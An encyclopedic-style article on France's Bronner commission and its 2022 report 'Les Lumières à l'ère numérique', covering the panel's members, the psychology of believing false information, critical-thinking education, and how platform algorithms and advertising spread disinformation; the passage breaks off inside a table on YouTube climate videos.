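# The Bronner commission, "Les Lumières à l'ère numérique", and its 2022 report on online disinformation

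## The mandate, the members and how the commission worked

The Bronner commission was a panel of experts that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, set up on 29 September 2021 to study the dangers that digital media pose to democracy in France. Its official name was "Les Lumières à l'ère numérique" (the Enlightenment in the digital age), and the sociologist Gérald Bronner chaired it. Its 14 members worked for about a hundred days and produced a report of about 120 pages, also titled *Les Lumières à l'ère numérique* (2022), with 30 recommendations, R1 to R30. Most of the report concerns disinformation, meaning false or inaccurate content that someone creates to mislead. Macron received the report on 11 January 2022, three months before a presidential election. The legal scholar Rachel Griffin writes in *The Bronner report on disinformation hints at Macron's political priorities* (2022) that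 he welcomed the recommendations in general terms without indicating which he would carry out.

### Macron's letter

Macron gave his reasons in a letter to Bronner, which the commission printed at the front of its report. He wrote that for decades a few shared occasions, such as the television news and the daily paper, had shaped how the French got their information. Now the traditional media were in decline, and self-published content was finding its audience through ideological affinity or the accidents of algorithms. He acknowledged that this had helped some people, such as enthusiasts of subjects the market had neglected. His two examples of harm were the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, by rioters who believed the presidential election had been rigged, and the rise of anti-vaccine movements in France. He claimed less for the second, writing only that the movements would have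 made the health situation worse if they had prospered.

Bronner thought vaccines were a major factor in the decision. He told the magazine L'Express that he had the impression Macron was particularly watchful about the anti-vaccine movement, according to *Macron's anti-conspiracy commission hit by resignation* (2021), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report published by MalaysiaNow. AFP also reported that Macron was worried about disinformation ahead of the 2022 elections.

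Macron made four requests in the letter. He wanted a review of current knowledge, readable by the general public, on how the internet affects citizens' information, their relations with others and their exposure to cognitive biases. He wanted proposals on education, prevention, regulation and the prosecution of people who spread hate, to free society from "filter bubbles", in which personalising software supposedly shows people only what they already agree with. He asked for new common spaces for democracy and citizenship online. Finally, he asked for a historical and geopolitical analysis of the threats that reach France through the internet, with measures for the French, European and international levels. The deadline was January 2022.

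### Bronner and the deregulated market

Macron told Bronner that he had been among the first to warn of the dangers of the internet, when most observers saw only progress. Bronner, a professor at the Université de Paris, works in cognitive sociology, the study of how collective beliefs form and disappear. He became known to a wider public through *La Démocratie des crédules* (The democracy of the gullible, 2013) and *Apocalypse cognitive* (2021). Three months before his appointment, he lectured at the Institut Diderot on whether the digital revolution endangers civilisation, the title question of Bronner (2021), *La révolution numérique met-elle en péril notre civilisation ?*.

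Bronner argues that the "cognitive market" is no longer regulated. The management scholar Antoine Masingue (2022), in *À propos de l'ouvrage de Gérald Bronner, Apocalypse cognitive*, explains the term as a market of ideas. Journalists, academics and the heads of unions and companies used to decide which ideas reached the public. Now anyone can publish online, so the supply of ideas has grown enormously and every account of the world competes with every other. Supply adjusts easily to demand, which Bronner thinks reflects the human brain's constant appetite for sex, fear and conflict. The "apocalypse" in his book's title means the revelation of these constants. Eighteenth-century thinkers had hoped that the most rational ideas would eventually win in free competition. In November 2022, Bronner told a committee of deputies that this hope was slightly too optimistic, at least in the short term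 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Gérald Bronner*, 2022).

The commission repeated much of this argument in its introduction, but left out the prehistory. It described a "massive deregulation" of the information market. On vaccines, for example, it said that anyone with a social network account can now contradict a professor from the Académie nationale de médecine, and may have a larger audience. The commission contrasted this with the Enlightenment ideal in its title, and used Kant's "dare to know" as the opening quotation. In the Collège de France interview *The whole point of the Enlightenment is to think through the contradictions*, the historian Antoine Lilti points out a difficulty with this ideal: people who denounce conspiracies also claim the right to examine established truths freely. He says they push that right to an extreme, whereas the Enlightenment also tried to preserve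 some authorities, especially scholarly ones.

Many of Bronner's colleagues rejected his thesis and his way of doing sociology. Corcuff (2018), in *Controverses dans la sociologie française*, traces the quarrel to *Le Danger sociologique*, a book that Bronner published with Étienne Géhin in October 2017 and that sociologists argued over mostly outside academic journals. The sharpest attack on *Apocalypse cognitive* came from Dominique Boullier (2021), a sociologist at Sciences Po, in *Le biais Bronner ou la reductio ad cerebrum*, five months before the commission existed. Boullier complains that Bronner explains everything by the brain and so has no need of history, culture or responsible parties. Bronner writes of a burglary of our attention, and Boullier answers that it is a burglary without a burglar. He also disputes Bronner's use of a 2018 study in *Science* on the faster spread of false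 news. Bronner took the study as a sign that credulity has a competitive advantage, but Boullier replies that the study itself attributes the faster spread to novelty. He adds that if the causes are as old as the species, politics can do nothing.

These objections apply more to the book than to the report. Two of the report's six chapters deal with companies, covering how platforms rank content and how advertising pays for it, and the commission made thirty recommendations, which hardly suggests resignation. But the members also wrote that the best response was probably "individual moderation", meaning each person's own vigilance about what to believe and share, as Bronner's approach would suggest.

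### The members

Thirteen people joined Bronner. Three were historians: Jean Garrigues, who works on French political history; Annette Wieviorka, a specialist in the Holocaust; and Iannis Roder, who also works on the Holocaust and teaches at a lower secondary school in Saint-Denis. The political scientists and sociologists were Roland Cayrol, who studies the media and public opinion; Anne Muxel, who studies how citizens, especially young people, relate to politics; and Laurent Cordonier, head of research at the Fondation Descartes, which investigates online information and disinformation. Frédérick Douzet is a professor of the geopolitics of cyberspace. Bertrand Warusfel, a professor and practising lawyer, works on security, defence and digital law. Rachel Khan, who trained in public law, is a writer and actor.

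The remaining four did more practical work. Aude Favre is a journalist whose YouTube channel, WTFake, debunks false stories. Since 2014, Rose-Marie Farinella, a former journalist, has taught pupils in the last year of primary school to tell information from fabrication. Rudy Reichstadt founded Conspiracy Watch, an online press service about conspiracy theories. Rahaf Harfoush, a Canadian anthropologist of digital culture, sat on the Conseil national du numérique, the state's advisory council on digital issues.

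Judging by the biographies in the report, no member was a computer scientist, economist, advertising specialist or experimental psychologist, although a third of the chapters deal with algorithms and money. For expertise in these fields, the members depended on the people they consulted.

The commission at first also included a surgeon, the urologist Guy Vallancien, whose appointment drew immediate protests. Le Quotidien du Médecin (2021) reported the objections in *Complotisme et fake news le Pr Vallancien maintenu dans la commission Bronner*. In June 2021 the Ordre des médecins, the profession's disciplinary body, had reprimanded him over a certificate that it judged untruthful. Critics also brought up the scandal over donated bodies at the Université Paris-Descartes, for which Vallancien denies any responsibility. Irène Frachon, the lung specialist who helped to expose the deaths linked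 to the drug Mediator, counted him among the senior doctors who had spent years playing down the Mediator affair. She feared that his membership would deepen the divide between citizens and the elites they criticise.

Bronner defended the choice on television on Sunday 3 October, saying that he had wanted competence and diversity and that Vallancien was a recognised surgeon. The next day, at their first working session, the members heard Vallancien at length and decided to keep him. On the Thursday he resigned, denouncing a "smear campaign". He said he could have stayed, but that it would have caused conflicts inside the commission, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le Pr Guy Vallancien démissionne de la commission sur le complotisme*. His departure, which Bronner confirmed without further comment, reduced the commission from fifteen members to fourteen. Frachon's complaint had been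 about trust rather than competence, and the commission later took up the subject of trust itself. Its members wrote that efforts against disinformation could succeed only if media and institutions rebuilt trust with all citizens.

### A hundred days of reading and hearings

The members had so little time that they decided at the start not to aim for completeness, as they acknowledge in the report. They read the scientific literature and earlier reports, held hearings and collected written contributions. Their annex lists well over a hundred people and institutions, including the education minister, the head of Viginum (the new state service that detects foreign digital interference), cognitive scientists, teachers, and the former Facebook employee and whistleblower Frances Haugen. The newspaper Le Monde and the news channel CNews did not answer the commission's requests.

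Summaries of 27 hearings are public, in Vie publique's *Sommaire des PV d'auditions*, and several show the members trying out ideas. They asked two law professors whether a social network could make the author of a doubtful post submit it to fact-checkers before publication. One of them, Valérie Laure Benabou, thought this impractical because fact-checking is slow, someone has to pay for it, and it raises a problem of free expression. The members asked another group, which included the philosopher Daniel Andler, about slowing down the loading of platforms that break the law. The guests preferred to slow the spread of the information itself. They also described social networks as a symptom, and possibly an amplifier, of an existing democratic failure. In the report's introduction, the members similarly call online disinformation a revealer and catalyst of society's ills.

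Hearings are less reliable when the witness is a company. The annex lists public affairs or communications staff for Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, and only Google's delegation included an engineering director. Outsiders can hardly check what such witnesses say without the companies' data. The members described the available knowledge as patchy, especially for France, and asked for more public research (R1) and for researchers to have access to the platforms' data (R20).

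### Terms and chapters

The commission uses "false information" (*fausse information*) as its general term for false or inaccurate content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Disinformation requires an intent to deceive. False information also includes *infox*, the French word for fake news that imitates the look of real news, as well as clickbait, conspiracy theories and "hyperpartisan" information. Hyperpartisan information reports real events with so strong a slant that the account may mislead, even if each sentence in it is true.

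The report's glossary defines a conspiracy theory as a story that wrongly attributes an event to a small group acting in secret, when a more plausible explanation exists. Somebody has to judge what is wrong and what is plausible, and at the hearing of November 2022 Caroline Parmentier, a deputy of the far-right Rassemblement National, asked who would do so. She also brought up Vallancien, but Bronner did not address this. He answered her main question by saying that he wanted no ministry of truth, and that the point was to assess the kind of argument people offer as proof, not whether a given plot was real. His answer is reasonable, but it does not quite match the glossary, which makes the wrongness of the explanation part of the definition and lists the lack of real evidence only as a usual feature.

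The report has six chapters and a conclusion, which the members counted as their seventh theme. The recommendations are numbered as in the consolidated list at the end.

| Part of the report | Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1 | Psychological and social mechanisms of belief | R1 |
| Chapter 2 | Algorithms | R2–R7 |
| Chapter 3 | The economy of false information | R8–R9 |
| Chapter 4 | Foreign interference | R10–R15 |
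| Chapter 5 | Law | R16–R23 |
| Chapter 6 | Critical thinking, media and information literacy | R24–R29 |
| Conclusion | Digital citizenship and immersive worlds | R30 |

Chapter 1 has a single recommendation of its own because its practical lessons reappear in chapter 6, as training for pupils and adults.

### What Macron asked for and what he got

The members were more careful about filter bubbles than Macron, who had written of them as a fact. They argued that the internet makes it easy to find support for a belief one already holds, but that this does not mean people meet fewer opposing views online than offline. They accepted that some believers in conspiracy theories gather in "echo chambers". According to Griffin's summary, they found the evidence on the effects of algorithms in general uncertain and contradictory. They still shared the fear behind Macron's phrase. They thought that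 a democracy needs what they called a common epistemic space, in which people may disagree but still argue about the same facts, and that this space was under threat.

The report largely left out another part of the second request, Macron's call for proposals on prosecuting those who spread hate. Bronner told the deputies that online hate was an important and very specific question that the report had not addressed and on which he did not consider himself competent. Some recommendations about money do mention hatred, such as R9, on crowdfunding platforms that may end up financing it.

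The report's introduction notes that belief in conspiracy theories is higher in countries with high unemployment and low trust in institutions. Griffin's broader complaint is that the members never returned to this point and that no recommendation addresses it. She is right about the recommendations, but Macron had not asked for social policy, and a panel with a hundred days and no economist was badly placed to offer any.

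The commission addressed the request for new democratic spaces only in its conclusion. There the members returned to a recurring concern of the report, that small, motivated groups such as opponents of vaccination are far more visible online than their share of the population warrants. They rejected censorship as a remedy and hoped that more citizens would take part. Their examples of what participation can achieve come mostly from science. Tela Botanica connects tens of thousands of professional and amateur botanists, who are revising the names of the plants of France. Players of the online game Foldit took three weeks to work out the shape of an enzyme linked to AIDS in rhesus macaques, a problem that had occupied scientists for ten years. The political example is Taiwan, where the digital minister, Audrey Tang, promoted platforms on which citizens deliberate and help to draft laws. These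 consultations settled disputes over Uber and online alcohol sales, though the members conceded that participation there remains limited and attracts people who are already well informed. None of the thirty recommendations would create such a space in France.

The conclusion's recommendation concerns the metaverse, the immersive virtual world that Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had just announced. The members expected harassment and hatred to do more damage there than on a flat screen. They cited a leaked note in which Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer of Facebook's parent company Meta, warned that repeated failures of moderation could threaten the company's existence. In R30 they proposed referring the ethics of virtual and augmented reality to the Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique, France's pilot committee on digital ethics, and perhaps later to an international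 group. The committee had already given an opinion on conversational agents, but the commission made no recommendation about them. Ten months after the report, when deputies asked Bronner about the metaverse, he said that it might not work at all and that nobody might take an interest in it.

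## Why people believe false information, and the case for teaching critical thinking

The commission argued in chapter 1 of its report that people accept false information mostly because they fail to check it. It therefore concluded in chapter 6 that France should teach people to check information, from primary school to the workplace.

### From trust to error

Most of what we know comes from other people, and research shows that we tend to accept new statements rather than reject them. The commission's members did not think this irrational. Family and friends mostly tell each other things that are true and rather banal, so it makes sense to believe by default and reject only what is wildly improbable. People can also check whether a claim and its source deserve trust, a capacity psychologists call "epistemic vigilance". Three-year-olds already prefer to learn from adults who seem kind or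 knowledgeable, and avoid those whom others have called liars.

People judge a new claim against what they already know, so those who know little about a subject may believe false information because they have little to check it against. Being misinformed is worse than being uninformed, because misinformed people are slower to change their minds when they meet reliable information.

People who know better can still believe false information, because checking takes effort and people tend to avoid effort. Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slower, reflective thinking that can overrule it. People who score higher on tests of reflective thinking are better at telling fabricated news from real news. When Bago, Rand and Pennycook hindered people's reflection in a 2020 experiment, their subjects became worse at spotting fabrications. The commission thought that social networks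 make reflection less likely, because they mix news with entertainment and often present a claim as an image with no link to a source.

Claims also seem truer the more often people encounter them, and a single earlier encounter can be enough to make a claim more believable. People remember claims better than their sources, so a story they doubted on an unreliable site may seem plausible when they see it again on a friend's page, partly because it is now familiar.

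The last factor is distrust. People who distrust the media, institutions and the government visit unreliable sites more often and believe more conspiracy theories. According to the commission, they look for alternatives to media they consider corrupt, find conspiracy theories there and become even more distrustful. This factor fits awkwardly with the others, because someone who looks for alternative sources is hardly inattentive. The commission partly addressed this problem in chapter 6, where it defined critical thinking as the ability to trust wisely after assessing the information and warned against doubting everything on principle.

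### Inattention or partisanship

A rival theory is that people believe political falsehoods because they want to. The commission accepted that we find news more credible when it suits our side. However, Pennycook and Rand had found that people are, on average, more likely to believe true news that hurts their side than fabricated news that helps it. Experiments on sharing also gave evidence against the theory. People sometimes share stories that they would call false if asked, and a discreet reminder about accuracy makes them less willing to do so. Such a reminder should have little effect on someone deliberately spreading a useful lie.

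At the Assemblée nationale hearing of November 2022, Bronner told deputies that "lazy thinking" predicts belief in false information better than political leaning or level of education does. He considered this good news, because teachers know ways to make people think analytically. But much of the evidence comes from Pennycook, Rand and their co-authors, and the commission warned that findings from the United States might not apply to France.

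Later research supports the commission on partisanship but complicates its account of credulity. In 2025 DITP, the government's department for public-service reform, reviewed the evidence for Viginum in *Lutter efficacement contre les manipulations de l'information*. According to the review, people distinguish true from false news fairly well, and are better at spotting false items than at recognising true ones. Political leaning seems to make them too sceptical of unwelcome news rather than too trusting of welcome news. If so, teaching people to be suspicious could lead them to reject more true news, which is already the more common mistake.

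### How much false information the French see

The commission admitted that researchers could not say precisely how much of what circulates online is false. For France it relied on a study by one of its own members, Laurent Cordonier, at the Fondation Descartes, where Bronner chaired the scientific council. Cordonier and Brest (2021), in *Comment les Français s'informent-ils sur Internet*, followed a representative panel of 2,372 adults for 30 days in autumn 2020, recording their online activity on computers, phones and tablets. The company Storyzy used an algorithm to sort 2,946 French-language sources into reliable and unreliable.

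The commission reported that 39% of the panel visited at least one unreliable source, and that this 39% spent on average 11% of their online news time, or 0.4% of all their time online, on such sources. It left out the figure for the whole panel, which Cordonier and Brest put at 5% of online news time, so a reader who took the 11% for a national average would more than double the true share. The panel spent only 3% of its time online on news, about five minutes a day, so unreliable sources accounted for roughly 0.15% of its time online.

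In the study, visitors to general disinformation sites also reported less trust in institutions and the media than other people did. Across the panel, though, people's trust in a source was very weakly related to whether they read it.

The study's main gap is social networks, because the researchers could not see people's personal feeds. The commission acknowledged that the study therefore underestimates exposure. Bronner later cited a survey by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that nearly 20% of the information on networks popular with young people was false. That figure is a share of content, not of reading time, so it does not contradict the 5%.

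Surveys of what people think they have seen are harder to interpret. According to Insee's *Informations jugées fausses en ligne*, 56% of French internet users said in 2023 that they had recently seen information they judged false or unreliable, up from 51% in 2021. Of those who had, 48% said they had checked it. But Cordonier and Brest found that people's accounts of their news habits match their behaviour only weakly. In a more recent survey by Arcom, the French audiovisual and digital regulator, 44% of respondents got news from social networks every day, but people used nine sources on average and mostly preferred news that a media outlet had edited (Aschieri, 2026, *S'informer*).

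### What five posts did to vaccination plans

The commission argued that even a little false information can do harm. Its main evidence was an experiment that Sahil Loomba and colleagues ran in September 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was available to the public. In both the United Kingdom and the United States, they showed five misleading posts about Covid-19 vaccines to 3,000 people and five accurate items to another 1,000. They asked everyone whether they would accept a vaccine, both before and after seeing the material.

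| Would "definitely" accept a vaccine | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 54.1% | 42.5% |
| After five misleading posts | 48.6% | 39.8% |
| After five accurate items (implied) | about 54.8% | about 46.2% |
| Gap between the two groups afterwards | 6.2 points | 6.4 points |

Among people who saw the misleading posts, firm intention to be vaccinated fell by 5.5 points in the UK and 2.7 in the US. The commission was right to report a gap of about 6 points in both countries, because it was comparing these people with a control group that saw accurate information. The exact gaps come from Dunning's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*, Imperial College London's announcement of the study. She describes them as falls from the starting level, but that is inconsistent with the other figures. Adding the gaps to the second row gives the third. In the control group,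 firm intention hardly changed in the UK but rose by nearly 4 points in the US. More than half of the American gap therefore seems to reflect the benefit of accurate information rather than the harm of false posts.

The result also reflects what people said, moments after reading, that they would do. Heidi Larson, who led the study, said that it could not reproduce a real social network. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) found that seeing a single true or false item about vaccination did not significantly change people's willingness to be vaccinated. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, compares Loomba's experiment with several others and concludes that the average effect on intentions is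 small. The DITP found no scientific consensus that believing false information directly changes what people do, though it added that such effects are hard to measure. Loomba's experiment can support little more than the commission's own claim of a negative effect "at least in the short term".

### Conspiracy theories

The commission gives more weight to social causes when explaining conspiracy theories than it does in the rest of the chapter. It wrote that people who suffer or fear poverty, stigma or a loss of status are especially drawn to these theories because they make sense of their situation and give the injustice a single cause.

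The commission listed many effects of conspiracy theories. In experiments, reading them made people less inclined to vaccinate themselves or their children, to act against climate change or to vote. It also increased prejudice against other groups. The evidence on violence is weaker. The commission wrote that some theories are strongly suspected of helping to radicalise extremist groups, and it cited surveys in which people who believed conspiracy theories about Covid-19 were more likely to report violent intentions. This correlation cannot show whether the belief produced the intention or whether angry people are drawn to theories that justify their anger.

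The DITP describes a school of thought which holds that false information succeeds because people already want it, out of distrust, insecurity or a feeling of abandonment. It can still be dangerous without converting anyone. Propaganda against a minority, for example, may persuade people who are already hostile that others share their hostility, and so make them more willing to act on it.

### Prevention or correction

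The commission cited a meta-analysis that found fact-checking works, but it preferred prevention. Its members argued that the people most attracted to false information are the least receptive to corrections, and that a correction may even strengthen a false belief. They added that repeating a false claim to refute it may make it more familiar and so more credible. Because people take criticism better from their own group, the commission concluded that each person is their own most effective critic.

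The evidence that corrections backfire is poor. In a footnote to the French word for "backlash", the members cited a paper by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock. In three large survey experiments, Guess and Coppock gave people information that contradicted their opinions and saw no backlash, even under conditions that should have favoured it. The footnote may be there only for the term, but a reader would take it as support for the effect. The DITP reports that researchers have recently had difficulty confirming the effect and mostly find that corrections either help or do no harm. It even recommends restating the false claim before correcting it, because the contrast helps people remember the truth.

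Corrections have other weaknesses. The old belief can return after a few days. People who read fact-checks of political claims also come to trust other information less and see the media as more biased, which is a serious drawback if distrust is part of the problem.

Later evidence concerns committed believers, whom the commission thought hardest to reach. Costello and colleagues (2024) had people talk to an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model answered each person's own arguments. According to the DITP, this reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect extended to theories the conversation had not covered. By the commission's reasoning, this should not have worked well, because the model belonged to nobody's social group and offered corrections. Perhaps many earlier corrections failed because they answered arguments the believer had never made.

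The commission favoured "inoculation", in which people see a weakened form of a misleading argument, together with its refutation, before they encounter the full version. The DITP cites a meta-analysis of 42 studies with more than 42,000 participants. Inoculation made false information seem less credible to them and true information more credible, but it did not significantly change their intention to share false information. The effect of inoculation against a single claim can wear off within two weeks to two months unless people get a reminder. Lessons on general manipulation techniques, such as the use of fake experts, have longer-lasting effects and carry over better to new subjects.

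Critics doubt that even the immediate gain is always real. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies, and their results suggested that people had become more likely to answer "false" but no better at telling true from false. Games in which players produce disinformation may avoid this problem, since players seem to rate false items lower while rating true ones as before. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation in a simulated social network and found that participants knew the techniques better afterwards but did not always notice them in use. The DITP weighed this evidence and found no solid proof that inoculation works clearly better than correcting false information afterwards.

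### What the commission wanted taught

Bronner told the deputies that critical thinking differs from media and information literacy (EMI). EMI, which has been part of the French school programme since 2013, teaches pupils how information is produced, spread and checked, including by algorithms. Critical thinking means learning to examine one's own reasoning and to recognise situations where intuition tends to mislead.

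To teach critical thinking, the commission proposed that teachers map the points in their syllabuses that pupils find most counter-intuitive, and the mistakes these usually cause (R25). A biology teacher, for example, could explain why pupils find the theory of evolution hard to accept as well as why it is true. Lessons in mathematics, physics or economics could address the confusion of correlation with cause. History lessons could examine the idea that whoever benefits from an event must have caused it, which the members called the prologue to every conspiracy theory. They did not want a separate course, because such errors occur in every subject. Bronner said that teaching critical thinking across subjects also gave the best hope that pupils would apply it elsewhere. He suggested starting in the first year of lower secondary school and estimated that the main cost would be training teachers.

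The other recommendations concern organisation:

- R1 asks for more French research on how common disinformation is, what it does and how it works.
- R24 would give one body the task of collecting data, designing standard tests and evaluating teaching materials, with an interministerial delegation to coordinate the work.
- R26 would make critical thinking and EMI a *grande cause nationale*, a label for an official national campaign, with public-interest messages in the media.
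- R27 would make training in both systematic for pupils from primary school onwards and for teachers, and strengthen the network of regional coordinators.
- R28 would make school heads, inspectors, local politicians, human resources managers and librarians aware of the subject.
- R29 would extend the training to universities, cultural institutions and workplaces.

R24 is the most important of these, because the commission had found plenty of activity but little measurement. The Clemi, the state centre that trains teachers in EMI, had the equivalent of 19 full-time staff nationwide in 2019, and its regional network had 33 people. Teachers usually had to find time for EMI within their own subjects. The members cited research showing that courses in critical thinking can work, especially with discussion, realistic problems and mentoring, but conceded that researchers seldom test whether the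 skills last. They were less careful about EMI, calling its benefits "largely proven" in Finland on the basis of a magazine article and an index that compares countries, neither of which is a test of teaching.

Better evidence now exists, and the DITP concludes that media literacy training helps people tell true from false, and that even a list of twelve tips helped in the United States and India. Longer courses do not seem to work much better than short ones, while games and active participation help. An evaluation of Learn to Discern, a programme run by the American non-profit IREX, found better habits, such as checking several sources, up to eighteen months later. But evaluators of the programme in Ukraine, and of another by PEN America, also found that lessons devoted only to spotting bad sources can make people distrust all media. Bronner had raised the same concern in 2022, when he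 told deputies that France did not measure the effects of its teaching and that universal distrust was not the aim.

### What France has done since

Macron responded to the report by saying that education and support for a free press were the way to fight false news, according to Aceprensa's *France debates making fake news a crime*. At the November 2022 hearing, the deputy Alexandre Portier pointed out that the 2023 research budget contained nothing to implement recommendation R1. Bronner replied that France needed research posts reserved for the study of false information and human cognition, and that working across disciplines often harms an academic's career.

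That autumn, the Assembly's culture and education committee began a short inquiry, led by Violette Spillebout and Philippe Ballard, into critical media education. At the hearing, deputies from several parties supported the idea of a *grande cause nationale*, which the government had not yet adopted.

The DITP's September 2025 review partly fulfils R24 by gathering evidence and rating its strength. However, it relies mainly on international studies, and the two media literacy programmes it presents in detail both come from IREX. It also calls for rigorous evaluation of any measure the state adopts as a result, more than three years after the commission proposed a body for this purpose. In June 2026 the Académie des technologies (2026) published its own recommendations on "toxic information", which it defines as any information that makes people less able to understand their surroundings and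 act in their own or the general interest. Its examples of existing work include La main à la pâte, a foundation the commission also named among the groups active in this kind of education.

### A social problem or an individual one

Boullier's objection to Bronner's book, if applied to the report, is close to Griffin's complaint that the commission's members identified social causes but proposed a remedy aimed at individuals. The members wrote that loss of status makes people receptive to conspiracy theories and that distrust leads them to unreliable sources, but recommendations R24 to R29 would change only how people reason and what they know about the media.

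The DITP gives the objection some support, even though most remedies backed by good evidence are individual. Researchers can test a lesson or a game much more easily than a policy against isolation or insecurity, so lessons and games are bound to be overrepresented in the literature. The DITP warns that this can draw too much attention to individual remedies, which assume that people share false information mainly because they cannot recognise it. At the Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde sur l'information et l'éducation à l'ère du numérique* (2023), the essayist Arthur Grimonpont argued for a "collective and legislative" response to platforms, because someone who leaves social networks still lives in a society affected by them.

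The commission recommended teaching critical thinking partly because France could decide on its own what to teach, whereas many of the commission's other recommendations depended on the goodwill of large companies or on a struggle with them. It also saw education as the remedy least dangerous to freedom. Bronner repeated this to the deputies, adding that regulating a market of opinions is always risky in a democracy. He also wanted platforms to pay for far more human moderators, and he wanted public broadcasters to stay out of the competition for attention.

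Several deputies worried about who would do the teaching. Sophie Blanc, of the Rassemblement National, asked who could teach doubt and analysis objectively, and Annie Genevard, of the conservative Les Républicains, asked how to guarantee neutrality. Bronner answered that recognising an error of reasoning is politically neutral, and that a teacher's opinions were less likely to intrude on such teaching than on an ordinary lesson. That is plausible for teaching the difference between correlation and cause, but less so for EMI, where a teacher has to say which sources deserve trust.

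Isabelle Périgault, also of Les Républicains, asked why the effort should go beyond schools. Bronner answered that older people share the most false information, although the DITP has since found the evidence on age contradictory. Adults are also harder to teach, because nobody can oblige them to attend and those who distrust institutions are the least likely to volunteer. The DITP adds that media training can deepen people's distrust if it comes from a source they consider unreliable, as some consider the state. Ministries, schools and local authorities would provide much of the training in R27 to R29, so it may be least effective for the people chapter 1 describes as most at risk.

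## How algorithms and advertising spread and fund false information

Changing how platforms rank posts or where advertising money goes also affects people who would never attend a course. The commission discussed both subjects in chapters 2 and 3 of its report.

### Echo chambers and polarisation

The commission opened chapter 2 by warning readers not to exaggerate the influence of algorithms. Some researchers had found that social networks enclose people in "echo chambers", where they mostly meet arguments for what they already think. Others had found that people often encounter disagreement on these networks and see news from more varied sources than they do offline. The commission cautioned that varied sources can still give a narrow view of the news, as when someone reads single articles from ten newspapers, all on one favourite subject. It thought political polarisation probably had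 several causes, and found no firm answer in the research on how much social networks contribute.

According to the minutes published by Vie publique, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and his colleague Sacha Yesilaltay told the commission that social networks mostly amplify existing problems, but probably do increase "affective polarisation", or hostility towards the other side. Their explanation was almost the reverse of the echo-chamber theory: users meet more opposing views online, especially the most radical ones. If they are right, the popular remedy of showing users opposing views could backfire. The deputy Laetitia Avia, for example, suggested at her own hearing that algorithms should show opponents of vaccination some posts in favour of it.

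### Algorithmic editorialisation

Software selects and orders the posts on a social network, much as editors decide what goes on a newspaper's front page. The commission calls this algorithmic editorialisation. Platforms make their money by selling advertising space, so they design the software to hold people's attention. It records which posts people react to, comment on and share, and places similar posts higher, where more people see them and react to them too.

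The commission's main example was Facebook, which it said had given expressions of anger five times the weight of a "like". This is only partly right. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reported, from internal documents, that from 2017 the ranking software counted any emoji reaction as five likes. Nieman Lab (2021) lists "love", "sad" and "wow" alongside "angry", so a loving reaction could raise a post's ranking as much as an angry one. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Post for turning a general change into a story about anger.

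In 2019, Facebook's researchers found that posts drawing angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight as a 'like'*. The company dropped a proposal to give reactions less weight that year, then cut their weight to one and a half likes in 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. It later reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero. The commission mentioned neither reduction.

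The commission also described a change that Facebook made in 2018, called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). MSI was meant to show people more from friends and family, partly by estimating how likely they were to like or reshare a post. The whistleblower Frances Haugen told the commission that this had favoured extreme content. She explained that people tend to ignore reshared posts unless one of their five closest friends sent them or the content is extreme enough to catch the eye. She said that Mark Zuckerberg had refused to switch MSI off in countries at risk of political violence, even after the company knew of the effect. The commission wrote only that Facebook had not switched it off.

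Facebook's head of public affairs in France, Anton Maria Battesti, presented MSI as proof of good faith because the company had kept it even though it reduced viewing by millions of hours a day. He and Haugen could both be right, because people can spend less time on a network and still see angrier posts. His other claim, that most of what appears in a feed is not chosen by an algorithm, is hard to reconcile with the documents on how Facebook weighted emoji reactions.

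The commission's introduction also says that each word of indignation makes a tweet 17% more likely to be reshared. The source is *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017), which examined 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Its main figure is 20%, not 17%, and applies to "moral-emotional" words, a wider category than indignation. ZME Science's *Morally outraged tweets spread better largely stay within red blue bubbles* gives "hate" as an example. The effect was stronger within the liberal and conservative camps than between them. Because the researchers only observed existing tweets, they could not show that the words themselves caused the sharing. The figure is also weak evidence about ranking software, because it concerns what people chose to share.

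### Social calibration

People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Social networks can distort this sense of how common an opinion is, which the commission calls social calibration.

The first is popularity bias. Software promotes posts that already have many likes, comments and shares, which brings them even more. Past a certain point, a post keeps spreading because it has already spread, whatever its quality, and repetition makes it more believable. The counts also affect viewers directly. In a 2017 experiment, Spartz and colleagues showed people a YouTube video on climate change with a low or a high view count beneath it. The count influenced how important participants thought the issue was to other Americans.

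The second distortion arises even without algorithms, because we tend to choose friends who resemble us. This is easier online, where opinions are visible and blocking someone takes a click. A person whose friends all applaud posts against a vaccine may conclude that most of the country agrees.

### Asymmetric influence

A small group can look large if its members are more active than everyone else. The commission's example was Facebook before the pandemic, where opponents of vaccination had become dominant over supporters. Recommendation systems worsen such imbalances by steering new followers to accounts that already have many. The commission thought that influencers could set off a cascade by sharing false information, though it did not accuse them of producing most of it.

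Motivated groups can also take over search terms that return few results, which researchers call "data voids". Just after a terrorist attack, for instance, few articles about it exist, so a group that publishes quickly can supply much of what people first find.

The commission had a good illustration of this but misread it. It wrote that 54% of the videos found by searching for "climat" on YouTube were climate-sceptical. In fact, Joachim Allgaier had searched for ten English terms and examined the first 20 videos for each. Science News' *Climate misinformation may be thriving on YouTube, a social scientist warns* gives his counts:

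| Content of the 200 videos | Number |
|---|---|
| Support the scientific consensus | 89 |
| Show a neutral debate between scientists and sceptics | 4 |
| Deny that humans cause climate change | 16 |
| Promote conspiracy theories | 91 |

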